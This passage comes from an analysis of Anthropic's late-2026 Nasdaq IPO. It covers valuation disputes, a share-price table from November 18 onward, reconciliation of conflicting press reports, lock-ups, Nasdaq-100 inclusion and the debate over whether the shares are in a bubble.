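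The skeptics' starting point is also already out of date. New Constructs cited an operating margin of minus 175% for 2025, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was minus 3%, according to Sacra. Even the 1,000% growth for 2026 looks achievable, because Anthropic needs only about $17 billion of revenue in the fourth quarter, the same as in the third. The important disagreement is about 2028 and later, when cheap open models could force down prices. New Constructs thinks they will, and it is hard to tell from Anthropic's accounts so far whether that is right.

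In *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook told Lauricella what a $2 trillion valuation would require. Gross margin would have to rise from his estimate of 44% to 70%. Anthropic later reported 85%, but Rolfes may have allocated compute costs differently, so that figure doesn't show that the company meets his condition. He also wanted free cash flow that the next generation of compute wouldn't use up, which is a more demanding test.

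*Why Morningstar Thinks Anthropic Is Worth $1.7 Trillion* (Khan, 2026) gave a somewhat higher value than Damodaran's. If that figure covers all issued and promised shares, it comes to about $94 a share. Morningstar kept its estimate on the first day of trading, when the shares closed only slightly above that level.

Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, rejected such valuations altogether, arguing that nobody can forecast the cash flows of a company whose main product barely existed a few years ago, and that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics. He joked that analysts get $1 trillion or $1.5 trillion depending on whether they assume permanent growth of 3% or 3.5%. That exaggerates the effect, because at Damodaran's cost of capital the change would add only about 8% to the company's value at the end of the forecast. But raising yearly growth from 31% to 36% over ten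 years adds about 50%, and nobody can forecast growth that precisely. The models are more useful for showing what a buyer must assume to justify a price than for finding the right price.

### The share price since November 18

| Date | Price | Compared with $83 |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, open | $111.50 | +34% |
| November 19, high | $115.10 | +39% |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| November 24, low | $75.61 | -9% |
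| November 24, close | $81.91 | -1% |
| November 27, close | $91.88 | +11% |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| December 3, close | $121.04 | +46% |
| December 4, high | $124.17 | +50% |

The prices up to November 24 come from Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). The shares may have fallen further that week. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), an automated summary of other outlets' reporting, gives a low of $73.85 but no date.

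Investors who received shares in the IPO fared very differently from those who bought at the opening. Someone who paid the opening price of $111.50 was down 27% by the close on November 24 and did not break even until December.

Reports of the share price in early December conflict. MarketWatch gave the December 3 close as $121.04. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026) reported that the shares rose 10.98% to close at $91.88 on "Friday", which would be December 4. Both can't be right, because $91.88 would be a 24% fall from the MarketWatch figure.

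EconoTimes almost certainly repeated the figures for the previous Friday. Its *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) had reported the same gain for November 27. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reported the next trading day's rise, which takes the price from $91.88 to $106.45, the close CNBC gave for November 30. As a further check, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, had the shares down 5.45% at $114.44 shortly after the market opened on December 4, which implies a previous close of $121.04.

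### Why the shares fell and then recovered

Anthropic listed during a sell-off in technology stocks. Major US indexes reached seven-month lows on the day of its debut, and Asian markets fell by up to 4% the next morning, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). On November 20, the Nasdaq Composite lost 1,261 points. *Nasdaq Dives 1,261 Points as Anthropic, AI Stocks Sink* (Venema, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 and the Dow had joined it in a correction, a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak.

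The sell-off in AI stocks probably hurt Anthropic, which also contributed to it. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) described the company as a widely used proxy for AI stocks, and investors had hoped its listing would revive the sector. When its shares fell instead, some investors had another reason to sell other AI stocks.

Employees could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day, which added to the potential supply of shares. Based on NPR's estimate of their stake, that was at most about $23 billion of stock, more than a quarter the size of the initial sale. Actual sales were probably much smaller, because employees can't sell shares they haven't yet earned and many would have wanted to wait. Even a few billion dollars of selling could have pushed down the price in a weak market.

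Faridi noted that the founders sold almost $2 billion of stock. The sale may have looked bad, but it took place in the IPO itself, so it can't have added to the selling after the debut.

The underwriters had little reason to buy shares to support the price, because they had already used their whole over-allotment option. If they had waited until the price dropped below $83 the following week, they could have bought up to 147 million shares on the market. At $81.91 each, the shares would have cost $12.0 billion, leaving the banks a small profit. The purchases would probably have softened the fall, but Anthropic would have received $12.2 billion less.

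The wider market contributed less to the recovery. Between November 25 and November 30, the Nasdaq Composite gained just under 4%, while Anthropic's shares gained 29%. During that period, rumors spread that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption, and on the 30th Amodei announced the pause in pretraining. MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) reported that Rob Oliver, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, had called the mood around AI "too bearish" and set a price target 13% above the share price at the time. Based on the November 30 close, that target would be about $120, and the shares passed it within three days.

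### The lock-ups

The 1.127 billion shares sold in the IPO were only about 8.5% of the total. Most of the rest belonged to founders, employees, Amazon, Google and earlier investors, the kinds of holders that lock-ups usually cover.

With so few shares available, small changes in demand can move the price a lot. The price also depends mostly on the most eager buyers. An early investor who thinks $121 is far too high can't sell during a lock-up. Doubters could borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less, but borrowing is harder and more expensive when few shares are in circulation.

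Lock-ups usually last about 180 days. A 180-day period counted from the pricing date would end on May 17, 2027, within the half-year in which OpenAI expects to list. Companies can also release shares in stages, often after publishing results, which spreads out the selling. Anthropic made one such early release when it let employees sell some shares on the first day.

A share price need not fall suddenly when a lock-up ends, because investors know the date in advance and those who expect heavy selling can sell before it. But about 12 billion Anthropic shares were not part of the IPO, more than ten times the number that were. If holders sold 5% of them, they would add about 600 million shares to the market, more than half the number in the IPO.

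### Joining the Nasdaq-100

Nasdaq announced on December 3 that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100 before trading opens on December 21. The index covers 100 of the largest nonfinancial companies listed on the exchange. More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets track it, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026).

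Newly listed companies used to wait months to join the Nasdaq-100. Before SpaceX's IPO, Nasdaq introduced a "fast entry" rule that lets a sufficiently large company join after 15 trading days. Anthropic's fifteenth trading day is December 10. According to 金融界's *Anthropic将于12月纳入纳指100，或吸引127亿美元资金* (2026), that date is so close to the index's annual reshuffle that Nasdaq is adding Anthropic as part of the reshuffle instead.

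Estimates of how much stock the funds will have to buy vary widely.

- Bloomberg Intelligence estimated about $4.6 billion, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100*.
- Inquisitr relayed an estimate of about $6 billion, including $4.5 billion from the largest such fund, Invesco QQQ.
- JPMorgan estimated about $12.7 billion, according to 金融界.

Each estimate depends on the share price, the amount of money in the funds and Anthropic's weight in the index. The price alone could explain the difference between the two lower figures. For example, 50 million shares would have cost $4.6 billion at the November 27 close and $6.1 billion at the December 3 close. The analysts may also have counted different funds, since QQQ's purchases alone would nearly equal Bloomberg Intelligence's total.

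JPMorgan's figure is about twice Inquisitr's, so the bank probably assumed a larger weight. On $800 billion of assets, the three estimates imply weights of about 0.6%, 0.75% and 1.6%, all small for a company of Anthropic's size. Even if the other companies in the index were worth $40 trillion, Anthropic's full weight at $1.58 trillion would be 3.8%, and funds would have to buy about $30 billion of stock. The analysts must therefore expect the index to count only part of Anthropic's shares, presumably because so few of them trade freely. Funds would then have to buy more as lock-ups end, which could absorb some of the selling.

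Index buying doesn't guarantee a higher price. AAP's *Anthropic nabs Nasdaq 100 spot after wild post-IPO ride* (2026) reported that SpaceX shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined the index in July. Traders know that index funds have to buy, so they can buy shares beforehand and sell them to the funds on the day a company joins. Anthropic's shares reached a record on the morning after the announcement, but within 20 minutes of the opening they were well below the previous day's close.

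Parekh compared index funds to geese that Nasdaq is force-feeding with new stocks. Under the old rules, a company had time to publish results before the funds had to buy. Anthropic will enter the index before it has reported a quarter as a listed company, and many people saving for retirement will own it without having chosen to. A saver with $10,000 in such a fund would hold only about $60 to $160 of Anthropic stock. The fast entry rule also helps these funds follow the largest companies, which they would do badly if they left one out for a year.

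### Mispricing and the talk of a bubble

IPO underpricing is usually measured by multiplying the first-day gain per share by the number of shares sold. Anthropic's shares closed $14.17 above the IPO price, a gain of $16.0 billion on the 1.127 billion shares in the IPO. Including the shares in the private placement raises this to $20.4 billion, close to Ritter's estimate of what the low price had cost Anthropic.

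By the same calculation, investors appear to have overpaid by $1.2 billion at the November 24 close and underpaid by $42.9 billion at the December 3 close. Only the first-day figure is much use for judging the banks' pricing, because the later prices reflect news and market moves that nobody could have known about on November 18. Even that figure is uncertain, since it would have been about twice as high at the opening price. A 17% rise is also close to the average for US IPOs since 1980, so it isn't evidence of unusual excitement.

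A fall below the IPO price is equally weak evidence of a bubble. The word refers to prices that rise because buyers expect to resell for more, whatever profits the company is likely to make. A general sell-off can pull down a sound company's shares, and overpriced shares can keep rising for years. The rise of almost 50% in the six trading days after the close of $81.91 is hard to reconcile with the claim that a bubble had burst.

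Between the low on November 24 and the high on December 4, the value of all issued and promised shares rose from about $1.4 trillion to $2.2 trillion. News about Anthropic's technology and its pause in training could justify some change, but it is hard to see how it could add more than $800 billion to the company's likely future profits. At least one of those prices was probably far from any reasonable estimate of value, though it is unclear which. Estimates can vary widely because they depend on ten years of uncertain growth, and the small number of shares in circulation makes it easier for the price to move between them.

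Comparisons with other AI companies can't settle whether Anthropic is overpriced. In June, PitchBook gave Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 on its own quality score and OpenAI 4.8. It calculated that investors were paying $117.7 billion per point for Anthropic and $177.5 billion for OpenAI, and concluded that one of them was mispriced. But both could be overpriced even if Anthropic is cheaper by this measure. Damodaran made a related point when he predicted that Anthropic would be "priced, rather than valued" in its IPO, based on measures such as run-rate revenue instead of expected cash flows.

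The best evidence against a bubble at the time of the IPO is that revenue had grown faster than the valuation since February, whereas in a bubble prices normally rise faster than sales. That argument is weaker at $121.04, because the valuation is back at 27 times revenue. Fast growth is also harder from $81 billion of yearly revenue than from $14 billion, and competitors are cutting their prices.
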